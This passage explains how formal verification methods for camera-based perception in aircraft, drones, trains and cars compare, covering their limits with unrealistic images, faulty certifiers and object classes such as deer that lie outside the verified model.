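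| Detector verification | Reduced YOLO, 52 × 52 pixels | Mostly small pixel changes | Proof that one picture still yields a detection |
| Generator in place of the camera | Taxiing and braking | Whatever the generator has learned | Proof for a region of starting states, if the generator is complete |
| Perception contract | Landing aircraft, drone | Any, if test data exist | Proof for the vehicle, test evidence for the camera |
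| Measured error rates | TaxiNet, 11,108 pictures | Conditions in the data | A probability of failure, if the rates still hold |
| Falsification | Railway pictures, 1920 × 1080 pixels | Anything one can render | A specific failure, and no proof if there is none |

Realism is a problem for every method in the table. In falsification, an unrealistic image produces one spurious failure, which an engineer can inspect and reject. A verifier proves robustness only for the conditions in its model, so if the model omits an effect such as glare, the result does not reveal the omission.

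A proof also depends on the correctness of the program that produced it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers. Some of these errors could lead a certifier to approve a network that isn't robust. Anyone can check a counterexample without relying on the program that found it, by running the network on the picture again.

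### Object classes outside the model

A proof covers only the set of images that someone has defined. In bound propagation and smoothing, the set contains altered versions of one photograph. In methods that use a generator, it contains the images the generator can produce, and a generator trained on empty taxiways can't produce a deer. A table of error rates has no row for deer either, so a proof based on one doesn't cover them.

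Adding a photograph of a deer doesn't help if the verifier checks the wrong requirement. It could correctly certify that the cow detector's label stays "not cow" at every brightness from dawn to noon, and the car would still hit the deer.

A contract can cover more cases, because one can write it for the distance to any solid object. The proof about the brakes then holds for a deer, a sofa or anything else that perception reports in time. Testing must again check whether perception does so, and the tests can include only objects that somebody thought of or happened to record.
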